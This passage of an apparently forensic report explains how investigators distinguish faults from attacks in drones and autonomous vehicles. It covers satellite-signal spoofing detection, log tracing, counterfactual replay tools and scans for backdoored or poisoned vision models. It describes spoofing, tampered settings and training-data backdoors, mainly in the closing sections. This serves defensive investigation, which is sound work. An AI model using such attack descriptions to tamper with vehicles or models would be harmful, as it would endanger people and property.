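| No | Yes | Stealthy attack |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

In simulations of a drone's pitch and climb, the detectors produced these patterns for a fault, a covert attack and the two together. A replay attack, in which old measurements replace current ones, was harder to interpret because it hid a simultaneous fault and only the machine's detector raised an alarm. Investigators who find replayed data therefore can't assume that the machine had no fault.

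The method also has practical limits. The detector at the machine needs the controller's target, which Xue and colleagues concede it generally can't get in real time. They therefore consider only targets that are zero or follow a fixed pattern. An attacker who falsifies measurements without hiding the effect could also set off both alarms, and the table would then wrongly indicate a fault.

Satellite spoofing causes a worse mistake because the false signal enters the receiver before either detector can check it. The controller responds correctly to the false position, so the alarm at the machine does not sound. If the other alarm sounds, the method classifies the attack as a fault. Taheri and colleagues' method, which also places filters at both ends, has the same weakness because it assumes that an attacker can reach only the communication channels.

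### Signs of jamming, spoofing and a broken receiver

Investigators need radio measurements from the receiver itself to find a false satellite signal. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines two measurements available from a receiver costing less than $400: the total power in the satellite band and each satellite's carrier-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of its signal relative to the noise. Satellite signals are weaker than the background noise when they reach the ground, so the total power hardly depends on how many satellites are in view.

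The two measurements move differently in each situation:

- **Jamming** raises the power, and the ratio falls by about 1 decibel for each decibel of added power.
- **Spoofing** raises the power, but the ratio stays higher than that relationship predicts.
- **Buildings** change the ratio by blocking or reflecting signals, while the power stays about the same.
- **A fault in the receiver or its antenna** can make the measured power drop below its normal floor.

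Suppose a satellite normally has a ratio of 45 and the power rises by 10 decibels. Jamming should reduce the ratio to about 35. With the margins that Kriezis and colleagues use to limit false alarms, a ratio above about 40 counts as spoofing.

They tested the method in 2024 at Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where the authorities jam and spoof satellite signals. Their receivers detected interference more than 99% of the time, but identifying the kind was harder, as the range across receivers shows. The middle column uses a geostationary satellite, whose signal is steadier because the satellite stays in one place in the sky.

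| Transmission | Correctly classified, geostationary satellite | Correctly classified, GPS satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming on a single frequency | 99.7–100% | 99.0–100% |
| Jamming that sweeps across frequencies | 50.0–99.8% | 95.4–99.4% |
| Jamming that imitates a satellite code | 49.5–99.8% | 73.9–95.8% |
| Spoofing by rebroadcasting real signals | 53.3–66.7% | 0.0–2.9% |

Nearly all the misclassified spoofing appeared as jamming, so a log that indicates jamming is poor evidence that nobody tried to spoof the receiver. In two of the seven spoofing tests, the receiver shown in detail never locked on to the false signals, so there was nothing to classify. That explanation applies less to a drone that followed a false position, since its receiver must have locked on to something. The receivers at Jammertest also stood still under an open sky, whereas a moving drone among towers would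 have more variable readings.

Many receivers log their gain, the amount by which they amplify the incoming signal. They lower the gain automatically when the incoming power rises, so a sudden drop can reveal interference. In the receiver that Kriezis and colleagues used, one step of gain was a coarse 3.7 decibels, and strong interference pushed the gain to its limit. Interference in a neighbouring band can also change the gain. Investigators can learn how a particular model behaves by testing another unit of it. They could follow the experiment in *GNSS Jamming Detection with Automatic Gain Control (AGC) and Carrier-to-Noise Ratio Density* (2026), which replayed satellite signals recorded along a French railway and added 30-second bursts of jamming, each 5 decibels stronger than the last.

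A jump in the receiver's clock can be another sign of an attack. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* describes "meaconing", in which an attacker captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them nearby. If the transmitter is 600 metres from the drone, every signal arrives at least 2 microseconds late (600 metres ÷ 300,000,000 metres per second). A receiver that locks on to these signals will report the position of the attacker's antenna as its own, and its clock will jump by the delay. A restart can also reset the clock, so investigators should check whether the receiver restarted when the clock jumped.

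A sudden jump in position is easy to notice, but a competent spoofer can avoid causing one. TecnoAndroid's *GPS spoofing, in Norvegia un elicottero finisce in mezzo al mare* reports that in one Jammertest experiment, the position shown on the instruments moved gradually out into the Norwegian Sea.

| Sign | Jamming | Spoofing | Broken receiver or antenna | Can a careful spoofer hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
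| Total power | Rises | Often rises | Normal or low | Yes, by transmitting only slightly above the real signals |
| Carrier-to-noise ratio | Falls in step with power | Higher than the power suggests | Often low without added power | Yes, by adjusting power and adding noise |
| Receiver gain | Drops | Drops if the signal is strong | Stuck or erratic | Yes, with a weak signal |
| Clock | Lost or noisy | May jump at the takeover | May jump or drift | Yes, by aligning the false signals in time |
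| Position | Usually lost | Jumps or slides | Lost, frozen or wrong | The jump, but not the final error |
| Motion sensors | Continue after the fix is lost | Disagree with the fix | Disagree with the fix | Only by moving the position slowly |
| Neighbouring receivers | Lose the signal too | Often show related errors | Work normally | Only by reaching a single receiver |

The spoofer also has to hide where the signals come from. Real satellite signals arrive from across the sky, whereas a single transmitter sends all its counterfeit signals from one direction. Madrid Airport has a system of nine stations, most of which can measure a signal's direction, but Kriezis and colleagues put its cost at millions of euros. Signal authentication may become a cheaper check. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, already offers a service that authenticates navigation messages, and in September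 2026 receivers at Jammertest calculated their position from a new encrypted signal for the first time. According to ESA, the two services will let receivers reject a wide range of spoofing attacks. Message authentication alone may not expose meaconing, which rebroadcasts genuine messages.

Evidence of jamming doesn't establish that an adversary was responsible. Military jamming preceded the New Mexico medical-plane crash, for example. sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) reports a "dramatic increase" in jamming by British military and law enforcement agencies, mainly because of drones. Before looking for an adversary, investigators should ask those agencies what they were transmitting.

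### What neighbouring receivers recorded

A strong false signal affects many machines in the same area, unlike a broken receiver, which affects only one. Ships allow a large-scale test of this idea because they continually broadcast the positions they get from satellite navigation. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed the tracks of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025.

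The researchers began with residuals, the differences between each ship's reported position and the position a Kalman filter predicted assuming constant speed and heading. They marked a position as suspicious if it was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, on land, or reachable only at more than 60 knots. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of the points in a 30-minute window were suspicious. They then looked for episodes that coincided across independent ships. This left 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing.

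Comparing ships is essential because isolated position errors are common. Before Raymaker and colleagues removed impossible positions, 36.1% of vessels had at least one residual above 5 kilometres. The researchers attribute anomalies that affect only one ship to a faulty transponder, a reused identification number or a crew falsifying its own position. One hotspot was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after what they describe as a spoofing incident. The same pattern had appeared there in January.

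The 5-kilometre threshold is too large to detect the delivery drone's 30-metre slide. It was set that high because ordinary errors from timing, reflections and disturbances in the upper atmosphere can reach hundreds of metres in ship data. A drone company would need to get raw measurements from receivers near the crash and look for shifts that began at the same second.

Neighbouring receivers can also agree on a wrong position. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule that required at least two ships to jump from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, to almost the same point, typically within 10 metres. Receivers that lock on to the same counterfeit signal tend to show this pattern because they all calculate the position it encodes. The rule identified events around Kaliningrad, St. Petersburg and the Black Sea, where several ships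 appeared to travel around the same smooth circles at the same time.

It also flagged many events around Amsterdam that recurred daily, and others near Stockholm, which Winkel and colleagues suspect are data errors rather than spoofing. The ships were in the same area, but they also shared a reporting network, and a fault in that network can affect several ships at once. Winkel and colleagues conclude that ship reports alone aren't enough to determine the cause. Drone investigators should therefore take their comparison data from each receiver's own memory.

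The shape of the affected area can provide further evidence. ASSURE's *Mitigating GPS and ADS-B Risks for UAS* (2023), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined a disruption around Dallas–Fort Worth by aircraft altitude, heading and location. Interference from a ground transmitter often reaches high aircraft at greater distances than low ones, because hills and buildings shield the low ones. A defect in one aircraft would not produce this pattern.

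### Following a value from the sensor to the command

Physical measurements can't show whether somebody changed a number after the sensor produced it. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing physical measurements with computer records in distributed energy systems, where a utility's software coordinates equipment such as rooftop solar panels, household batteries and electric cars.

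The method compares a suspicious value across three records: the measurement at the device, the network packet that carried it, and the log of the program that used it. If the measurement and the packet value differ, someone may have changed the data on the network. If all three records match but the value is far outside its historical range, the equipment probably has a fault.

The researchers also trace what happens inside the program. Their software reads the source code and graphs how each measurement affects later calculations and, finally, the command sent back to the equipment. In their example, it reduced the graph from 57 nodes to 41 by removing unimportant steps. An analyst then checks whether each logged value along the path follows from the values before it. An unexplained change suggests a memory corruption attack, in which an intruder overwrites data inside the running program.

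Ahsan and colleagues worked through five invented incidents:

| Case | What the records showed | Conclusion | True cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three records contained the same reading, 1,972,302, which was outside the historical range | Fault | Fault |
| 2 | The device recorded 1,156,740, but the packet and program had 1,430,308 | False data injected on the network | False data injection |
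| 3 | The incoming readings were normal, but a power value changed unexpectedly inside the program | Memory corruption attack | Memory corruption attack |
| 4 | The incoming readings agreed and were slightly unusual, and a power value then changed unexpectedly inside the program | Memory corruption attack | Memory corruption attack |
| 5 | The device recorded 1,972,302, but the packet and program had 1,896,739 | False data injected on the network | A fault, with an altered packet to mislead the analyst |

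In case 5, the attacker changed the reading by less than 4%. That was enough to hide the fault, because the method identifies a fault only if all three records agree. The analyst was right that somebody had altered the data but wrong about why the equipment had failed. Checking the device's own reading against its history, even when the packet disagrees, would help analysts avoid this mistake. In this case, they would have found a value outside the normal range and could have reported both a fault and an attack.

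The five cases show how the method works, but they can't establish its accuracy, because the researchers wrote the events and knew the answers. The method also needs complete logs and a history of normal readings, and an analyst still has to choose the relevant paths and judge the cause. Some of its inferences about intent are too strong, since a programming error can overwrite memory without an intruder, and a faulty connection can alter data in transit.

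Drones and cars also pass sensor values through an internal network to software and then to motors or brakes, so the basic comparison would carry over with two changes. A solar panel stays in one place, so its past readings are a reasonable guide to what is normal, but a vehicle's position and speed change constantly. Investigators should therefore compare a vehicle's readings with a prediction, which again means using residuals. They would also need a record from earlier in the data path, such as raw radio samples, because a spoofed position is already false when it leaves the receiver. Without it, all three of Ahsan and colleagues' records would agree, and investigators would wrongly conclude that the cause was a fault.

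For the delivery drone, the comparison might look like this:

| Earliest record that contains the error | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Raw radio samples | Spoofing or reflections |
| The receiver's calculated position | A receiver fault or altered firmware |
| The message on the drone's internal network | A bad connection or an intruder on the network |
| The position used by the flight software | A software defect or memory corruption |
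| The command to the motors | A control defect or an altered command |

Vehicles often don't save their internal network traffic, so the company would have to turn on recording before a failure. Tracing the calculations also requires source code, which is available for PX4 and ArduPilot but usually not for commercial cars. Tracing would help little inside a neural network, because almost every output depends on almost every input.

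Each row still contains both innocent and hostile explanations. If the error first appears on the internal network, investigators should inspect the connectors and look for a device or login that doesn't belong there.

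## Replaying the failure with one factor changed

Finding where a wrong value entered the system doesn't show that it caused the crash. The delivery drone's position was 30 metres off, but a gust might have blown the drone into the wall anyway. Investigators can test whether a factor caused the crash by re-running the recorded flight in a simulator with only that factor changed, a method known as counterfactual replay. If the crash happens with the factor but not without it, the factor was a cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) traces this "but-for" test to the philosopher David Lewis.

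### Why recorded readings are not enough

Investigators can replay a flight by feeding the recorded sensor readings back into the flight software, but only if they change nothing, because the readings depend partly on what the drone itself did. Suppose a gust accelerates the drone southwards at 2 metres per second squared while the motors accelerate it northwards at 1.5. The motion sensor registers the difference, 0.5 southwards. With another software setting, the motors might accelerate it northwards at only 0.5, and the sensor should then register 1.5 southwards. If the replay still supplies 0.5, the software is responding to a reading that the changed flight would not have produced.

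The same problem affects the delivery drone's false position. Investigators should not replay the recorded positions themselves. They should work out the error (the reported position minus the true one) and add it to wherever the simulated drone happens to be. They could then run four replays:

| Change to the replay | What it means if the drone no longer hits the wall |
|---|---|
| None | The log or the simulator lacks something important |
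| Remove the position error | The false position was a cause |
| Keep the error, but have the software compare it with the motion sensors | The missing comparison was a cause |
| Remove the wind | The wind was a cause |

None of these replays would show whether the error came from a reflection or a spoofer.

### Separating the wind from the motors

Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *RVPLAYER*, describe a tool that records the environment's effects separately from the vehicle's own. A shadow model runs on the drone during the flight. It is a set of equations, fitted to data from normal flights, that predicts how the drone should move in response to its motor commands. The tool attributes any difference to the environment:

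disturbance = measured rate of change − (F(s) + G(s)u)

Here s is the drone's state, such as its position, speed and angle, and u is the set of commands. F describes how the state changes by itself, and G describes how commands change it. In the example above, the model predicts an acceleration of 1.5 northwards, but the drone accelerates at 0.5 southwards, so the disturbance is 2 southwards. During a replay, the simulator applies that disturbance regardless of what the motors are doing.

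RVPlayer therefore doesn't need a wind sensor, but its "disturbance" includes everything the model didn't predict. That would include the effect of a motor delivering less thrust than the software commanded. An investigator who removes the disturbance and sees the crash disappear should check weather records and motor speeds before concluding that wind was the cause.

RVPlayer saves storage by logging disturbances less often when the model's predictions are good. The researchers use test flights to set a normal maximum for each prediction error. The logging rate depends on the error that is largest relative to its maximum. If that error is a quarter of its maximum, the tool logs at a quarter of the full rate, or 100 times a second for a typical control loop that runs 400 times a second. If any error exceeds its maximum, the tool logs on every loop. It also saves every command and changed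 setting, and records the drone's state and sensor readings twice a second. This approach produced about 93% less data than a simpler logger.

### A crash days after the tampering

In Choi and colleagues' main example, an attacker sends a delivery drone a command that raises one of its velocity gains from 0.6 to 5.7. The gain sets how strongly the software responds to an error in horizontal speed. For an error of 2 metres per second, the software requests an acceleration of 1.2 metres per second squared at a gain of 0.6, but 11.4 at a gain of 5.7, which is more than the acceleration due to gravity.

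For several days nothing happens, because the drone flies straight routes with gentle turns and its speed errors stay small. Meanwhile, the operators make other, legitimate changes to its settings. Then the drone makes a scheduled sharp turn in a strong gust, loses control and crashes.

| Replay | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | The drone crashes |
| Without the gust | The drone recovers |
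| Without the tampered setting | The drone recovers |
| Without an unrelated change of setting | The drone crashes |

The gust and the tampered setting both count as causes under the but-for test. Choi and colleagues call the setting the root cause and the gust its trigger. The replays alone don't justify that ranking, but it is reasonable because a delivery drone has to cope with gusts, and this one could have done so with its original gain.

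When many settings have changed, an investigator can't easily guess which changes to remove. RVPlayer uses a genetic algorithm, which tries a batch of combinations, keeps the best and varies them. It looks for the smallest change that prevents the crash without altering the flight beforehand. The second condition rules out solutions such as switching the drone off. For 12 attacks on settings, the search took 112 to 178 replays and lasted from 33 minutes to about two and a half hours.

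### When a sensor reading was false

If an unaltered replay does not reproduce the real crash, RVPlayer assumes that somebody spoofed a sensor. It first compares the crash site, which investigators can measure independently, with the last satellite position. If the two agree, it uses the satellite data to check the motion sensors, then checks the remaining sensors against the verified ones.

Once it has found the false sensor, it estimates when the trouble began. If the satellite position was false, it compares that position with the path calculated from the motion sensors. The gap between the two suddenly starts to grow when the spoofing begins, so the gap's second derivative (the change in its rate of growth) spikes then. For the delivery drone's slide of 1.5 metres a second, one reading a second would give a spike of about 1.5 metres per second squared. A motion-sensor error of 0.05 in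 the same units would barely obscure it. However, independent errors of 3 metres in each satellite fix would typically produce values of about 7, enough to hide the spike, so an investigator may have to smooth the data first. In the researchers' tests on drones and rovers, most estimated start times were wrong by about a second, and the worst by 2.3 seconds.

This procedure identifies which sensor was wrong, but not why. In flights over an urban area, Choi and colleagues degraded the drones' satellite signals to imitate the effect of tall buildings. RVPlayer correctly identified the satellite signal as the cause whenever a drone strayed more than a metre, although nobody was spoofing it. The researchers also argue that a drone's failure to see an obstacle before a crash "indicates spoofing", but low sun or a broken camera could also cause this.

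The same flights also allowed a physical comparison with one factor changed. Two of the drones were the same model, but one lacked protection against satellite glitches. During glitches of one to three seconds, the protected drone strayed at most 0.38 metres and the unprotected one 2.93 metres. For glitches longer than five seconds, the maximums were 2.21 and 8.26 metres. The glitches came at random times, so the conditions were not identical, but the comparison suggests that the protection prevented most of the error.

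Choi and colleagues report that in their main test, which covered 1,194 attack instances, RVPlayer found the cause of every attack that led to an accident. However, 1,146 of those instances were simulated satellite-spoofing attacks added to five recordings of real car journeys, and only 48 involved drones and rovers, so the evidence is less varied than it appears from the total.

### Tracing a crash to a few lines of code

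Replay can identify a dangerous setting without showing why the program accepted it. MAYDAY, an earlier tool that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) present in *From Control Model to Program*, searches for the flaw in the code. It works backwards through the flight log in two stages instead of replaying the flight.

A drone's software contains a chain of controllers for position, speed and acceleration, each of which sets a target for the next. In the first stage, MAYDAY finds the controller that went wrong first. It then uses the mismatch to infer how the error got in:

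- If the measured value departs from the target and also contradicts the next controller's measurements, the program probably mishandled sensor data.
- If the measured value departs from the target but agrees with the next controller's measurements, a changed setting or a faulty calculation is more likely.
- If the target departs from the mission plan, the error probably came from a mission command.

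The second stage needs an extra log because ordinary flight logs don't record which parts of the program ran. Kim and colleagues modified ArduPilot to record this for the 40% of its code blocks that handle flight control. MAYDAY traces the faulty value back through those records to the command or reading where the trouble started.

The researchers tested MAYDAY on ten simulated accidents caused by real ArduPilot bugs. It narrowed each search to between 22 and 137 lines of code, which always included the bug. Without the extra log, investigators would have had to examine thousands of code blocks rather than the 7 to 50 that MAYDAY selected.

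One of these accidents closely resembles RVPlayer's example. An operator raised the horizontal velocity gain to compensate for a heavy parcel, and the drone flew normally until it lost control in a 90-degree turn. Using MAYDAY, the researchers traced the crash to code that accepted any gain value without checking it. The operator's adjustment caused this crash, although Bulusu cites MAYDAY's cases as examples of firmware that failed to adjust to a changed load. Because the code lacked this check, an attacker could also have set an unsafe gain deliberately.

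In another case, a drone slowed to 15 centimetres a second to film an archaeological site and then would not speed up again. The program was supposed to reject any requested speed below 20 centimetres a second, but it mistakenly compared that minimum with the current speed instead of the requested one. It therefore accepted the slow speed and then rejected every later request. MAYDAY narrowed the search for the bug to 44 lines of code.

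Choi and colleagues compared the tools on 12 attacks that changed settings. RVPlayer identified the cause of all 12, while MAYDAY found the right region of code in six and the wrong region in the other six. In the gust example, every controller looked abnormal within a tenth of a second, and MAYDAY wrongly identified position control as the source instead of speed control. MAYDAY also needed about 40 times as much storage as RVPlayer. But MAYDAY was built to find bugs in control code, and Kim and colleagues state that it is unsuitable for sensor spoofing. The two tools would work well together, with RVPlayer identifying the setting and MAYDAY finding the missing check. Independent tests would be useful, since Purdue University researchers developed both tools and one of them, Xiangyu Zhang, co-wrote both papers.

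### Changing the scene and the software

A simulator can represent a gust as a push on a drone, but a driverless car responds to other cars, cyclists and traffic lights. Zhang also worked on a tool for these more complicated scenes, which Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe in *ROCAS*. In one of their examples, a simulated car running an open-source driving program called LAV stops without warning in a roundabout. ROCAS investigates in four steps:

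1. **Rebuild the accident** from the car's record of its own position and the vehicles around it.
2. **Change the scene but not the software.** When ROCAS removes a red truck from the road ahead, the car drives through, so the truck was the trigger.
3. **Compare the two runs.** ROCAS examines the messages between parts of the software to find which part first behaved differently.
4. **Restore the truck and change that part's settings.** The truck looked a little like a red light, so the vision model gave a braking probability of about 0.2. The program braked for anything above 0.1. Raising this threshold to 0.5 lets the car through, while raising its maximum speed makes no difference.

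The third step saves a lot of work. Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, has 1,114 settings, and comparing the runs reduced the number to search by about 86% on average. A search without this step found no answer in 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, taken from earlier research. ROCAS identified a responsible setting for ten types. In the other two, which accounted for seven accidents, the software lacked a necessary feature, so there was no setting to find. For example, some cars drove into kerbs or plants because they had no feasible route and no procedure for that situation.

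A setting that prevents one accident may still be a bad repair. In another case, LAV braked for a traffic light facing a different road, and ROCAS prevented the stop by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that threshold, the car might drive through a red light on its own road even if the model gave a braking probability of 0.8. The modified settings did better than the originals in 200 further tests, but those tests were slight variations on the same accidents. Investigators who use replay to approve a repair should include scenes in which the car ought to brake. Feng and colleagues describe ROCAS as a way to tune settings, not to fix them.

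### A stop sign on a billboard

Feng and colleagues introduce the problem with a real case in which a Tesla on Autopilot braked hard for a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard. With access to the software, an investigator could rebuild the scene and remove the billboard. If the car then drove past normally, the billboard was the trigger. The investigator could then restore the billboard with the stop sign painted out to see whether the printed sign was responsible.

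The advertiser did not intend to make cars brake, but every replay would give the same result if a saboteur had put up an identical billboard for that purpose. The simulator contains the billboard's position and appearance, but not the purpose of the person who paid for it. That purpose determines whether the billboard is a changed operating condition, as it was here, or adversary manipulation. As with the copied landing marker, evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the order for the artwork.

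Further replays might show that the car brakes for this image but ignores ordinary pictures of stop signs at the same size and distance. That would hint that somebody designed the image to fool the car, although vision models also make odd mistakes by chance. Either way, the manufacturer would need to stop the car from obeying printed signs.

### Newer tools

Rebuilding a scene takes time and may be impossible, so some newer tools work from the recording instead. HINT, which Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, uses language-model agents to propose which part of the driving software failed and check each proposal against the recording. It then compares the design documents with the code to find where they differ. On real bugs in Apollo, it ranked the faulty section of code in its top five 77.8% of the time. *From Ambiguous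 Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) proposes a similar approach for heavy vehicles.

These tools can identify a suspected fault with less work than ROCAS, but they don't test whether removing it would have prevented the failure. Investigators could use them to decide what to replay first.

ROCAS can find the trigger but not the faulty module or setting when a single neural network does all the driving. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes each object from a simulated scene in turn and measures how a learned planner's driving changes. The results give a standard for judging "attention" scores, which some researchers use to explain what a network responded to. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares search methods under limits of 100 to 400 simulation runs, measuring how often each finds a change that avoids the failure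 and how close the new case is to the original. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies replay to AI software agents by replacing a single action and letting the agent continue.

### When either cause was enough

The but-for test fails when two causes were each sufficient. Elimelech and colleagues illustrate this with two arsonists who drop matches in a forest. If either match alone would have started the fire, removing one would not have prevented it, so under the test neither arsonist caused the fire.

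Suppose a drone was about to lose control because of a tampered gain, just as a false position steered it into a wall. An investigator who removed one factor at a time would see a crash in both replays. Removing factors in pairs would reveal that either one was enough to cause a crash, and ten factors make only 45 pairs. But testing every combination of ten factors would take 1,024 replays, and 20 factors would take more than a million.

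Another approach is to start from a harmless scene and add factors back. Elimelech and colleagues do this with a simulated car, looking for a smallest set of obstacles that still produces the original type of crash on an otherwise clear track. For the drone, the false position alone would be one sufficient set, and the tampered gain, the turn and the gust together would be another. Investigators should also compare where and when each simulated crash happens. If removing the false position makes the drone crash two seconds later in a different place, the false position may still have caused the original crash.

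This problem may be rare in ordinary accidents. *AUDITA* (2026) draws on 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from US safety agencies. In every accident that involved several failures, they caused harm only in combination, so removing any one of them would have prevented the accident and the simple test would have worked. An attacker, however, may prepare a second method in case the first fails.

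### How far to trust a replay

A replay is only as accurate as its simulator. Choi and colleagues checked theirs by flying a real drone around a square with every combination of three changed settings, five times each. The replays stayed close to the real flights. Across all their vehicles and missions, the average position error was below 0.73 metres. That is small enough for replaying the delivery drone's 30-metre slide, but too large to show whether the drone would have missed a wall by half a metre.

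For close calls, investigators can run each replay several times with small variations in the wind and starting position and report how often the drone crashes. Even if the drone survives all 20 replays without the tampered setting, the true chance of a crash could be as high as 14%, because a 14% risk would still produce 20 safe flights about one time in 20. More replays would narrow that range, but they would not correct a mistake in the simulator.

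Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS only on simulated accidents, partly because companies rarely release data from real ones. After a real crash, an autonomous car's log may omit an object that the car failed to detect. If the car hit an undetected police car, for example, a replay from its log could show an empty road. Investigators would have to add the police car to the replay using video or measurements from the scene. They would also have to estimate how other drivers would have reacted if the autonomous car had behaved differently.

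Drone logs can have large gaps too. In one real flight with two detailed logging options turned on, 85.6% of the log entries were missing because the processor was too busy to save them. Attackers can also exploit the time between entries. In one test, researchers timed false gyroscope readings to fall between regular entries, but RVPlayer still detected the attack because the drone's recorded roll angle did not match the one in the replay.

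Both RVPlayer and MAYDAY rely on logs that nobody has altered directly. If an intruder deleted the record of the gain change, the replay might use the original value of 0.6, and the simulated drone would survive. RVPlayer would treat the absence of a crash as a sign of spoofing and start checking sensors that had worked normally. Investigators should therefore verify the log's hashes before the first replay.

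## Examining a learned model for tampering

A replay can show that a drone crashed because its vision model gave a wrong answer, but investigators must still find out why the model was wrong. Suppose the delivery drone's landing model mistakes a glass skylight for a landing pad. This may be an ordinary error of the kind every learned model makes. Someone may have altered the scene or the image to fool the model, producing a crafted input, or "adversarial example". Someone may have poisoned the training data, perhaps to install a backdoor. Or the drone may have been carrying the wrong version of the model.

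### Which checks to run first

The checks that need the least access are also the quickest, so investigators should usually work in this order:

| Check | What investigators need | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the model's hash with that of the approved release | The weights from the failed drone | Whether it had the wrong version or an altered one |
| 2. Run the recorded image through the saved model | The image, weights and settings | Whether the model really makes this error |
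| 3. Vary the image | The same, plus new photographs of the scene | Whether the error looks natural or crafted |
| 4. Scan for a backdoor | The weights and some ordinary images | Whether some pattern changes the answer on many images |
| 5. Trace the error to the training data | The training data and program, with records of who supplied what | Which examples taught the model the error |

If the saved model labels the skylight correctly in the second check, the problem is elsewhere, perhaps in the program that resizes images before the model receives them. If it repeats the mistake, the distribution-shift tests described earlier are also worth running, because a model that never saw a skylight in training can mislabel one without any attack. A company that rents its model from a supplier can often do only the second and third checks itself.

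### Crafted inputs and natural errors

To craft an image, an attacker typically calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's output, then slightly alters thousands of pixels to favour a wrong one. A person may not notice the changes. The effect often depends on exact pixel values, so investigators can test for it by making 100 copies of the image with slight noise, cropping or compression. If the model labels 90 of the copies correctly, the original is suspicious. If it still labels 95 of them as a landing pad, a natural error is more likely, since the skylight's frame might resemble the border of a pad.

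This test works less well on physical objects, because an attacker can design a printed pattern to work from many angles. Investigators then need to photograph the scene with and without the suspicious object and paste a picture of the object into unrelated images.

| Test | Natural error | Crafted input | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb the image slightly | Usually persists | Often disappears, unless the attacker designed it to survive | Usually persists while the trigger is visible |
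| Remove the suspicious object | Often persists | Disappears | Disappears |
| Add the object to unrelated images | Little effect | Varies, since some patterns work on many images | Most images get the same wrong answer |
| Try a model trained separately on trusted data | May make the same error | Sometimes makes the same error | Usually answers correctly |

These are only tendencies, since a natural error can also vanish after slight cropping if the model's top two scores were close. Investigators can get stronger evidence by tracing the image from the camera to the model, as they would any other sensor value, to see whether something altered it on the way.

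### Scanning for a backdoor

Neural Cleanse, an established backdoor scanner, tries to reconstruct a model's trigger on the assumption that it is small. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tested whether the reconstructed trigger could help find the poisoned training images after an attack. With simple digital triggers, such as a yellow square, more than 90% of the images flagged were poisoned. But the scanner found no trigger when the real one was a pair of eyeglasses worn by people in the photographs. A scan that finds no trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model has not been tampered with.

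### A drone that learns in flight

A hash is little help when a model keeps training during flight, because every update changes the hash. If the drone is also lost, the only model left to examine is the one its ground station held before take-off. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this situation.

In their main example, a military drone follows enemy tanks and trains on the images it collects, using its model's own answers as labels. The enemy puts a mark on its tanks, and the model gradually learns to rely on it. When the drone meets a tank without the mark, it loses the target and hovers, where the enemy can shoot it down or capture it. The ground station's copy of the model does not have this defect.

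FIRA works in four steps:

1. **Map the software before the flight.** FIRA analyses the drone's compiled firmware, without needing source code, to find which modules send messages to which others. It then sorts the model's neurons into groups that respond to the same visual feature, and measures how much each group contributes to each possible answer. Joining the two produces a causal graph that runs from the camera, through the model, to the motors.
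2. **Send part of the model home during the flight.** One full layer takes 5.5 megabytes per update, too much for radio links that typically carry 0.25 to 5 megabits a second. FIRA therefore sends only the most influential neuron groups, 70 out of 960 on the slowest link. It also sends messages between modules, giving priority to modules with many connections and fast-changing values.
3. **Rebuild the timeline after the crash.** FIRA finds the moment when the motors first behaved abnormally. It looks for the modules that had just sent them data, then for the modules that had sent data to those, and ignores any path with no messages at the time. In the tank example, the path leads back through the flight controls and the target-following model to the camera.
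4. **Rebuild and scan the model.** FIRA inserts the last weights received before the crash into the ground station's copy and runs an existing backdoor scanner on it.

The rebuilt model is a weak imitation of the lost one. With all 960 neuron groups, the trigger produced the wrong answer in 96% of the tank mission's test images, but with 70 groups it did so in only 11%. That was enough for the scanner, but an investigator who tried the mark on the rebuilt model might conclude that it hardly mattered. Scanners also look for patterns that cause errors when present, whereas this drone failed when the mark was absent, so investigators should also test pictures of tanks with the mark removed.

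The copy may also be out of date. Huang and colleagues give a size for each group that puts 70 groups at about 3.2 megabits, which would take 32 seconds to send at 0.1 megabits a second. They report an average of 1.8 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with that size. If the longer time is right, the copy on the ground might miss any poisoning in the last half-minute.

### What FIRA's 95.8% measures

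Huang and colleagues tested FIRA on 48 simulated crashes, covering four firmware versions, four types of mission and three link speeds. FIRA attributed 46 of them (95.8%) correctly. But the researchers had poisoned the model in all 48, so a program that always answered "the model was poisoned" would have scored 100%. The test included no crashes caused by wind, a flat battery, a broken motor or an error by an untampered model.

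The figure is therefore a detection rate and doesn't measure how often FIRA would flag a sound model as tampered with. Huang and colleagues recognise that a crash caused by wind or battery drain could lead to a false attribution. They rely on the scan in the last step to prevent this, but didn't test whether it does. Georgia Tech, where they work, announced that in tests FIRA "distinguished cyberattacks from environmental or mechanical issues", but the experiments in the paper don't support that claim.

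A fairer test would also include crashes involving unpoisoned models and count how many are wrongly blamed on poisoning. It would need many such crashes because, as with repeated replays, finding no errors doesn't rule them out. Even after 48 crashes without a false accusation, the true rate of false accusations could still be 6%.

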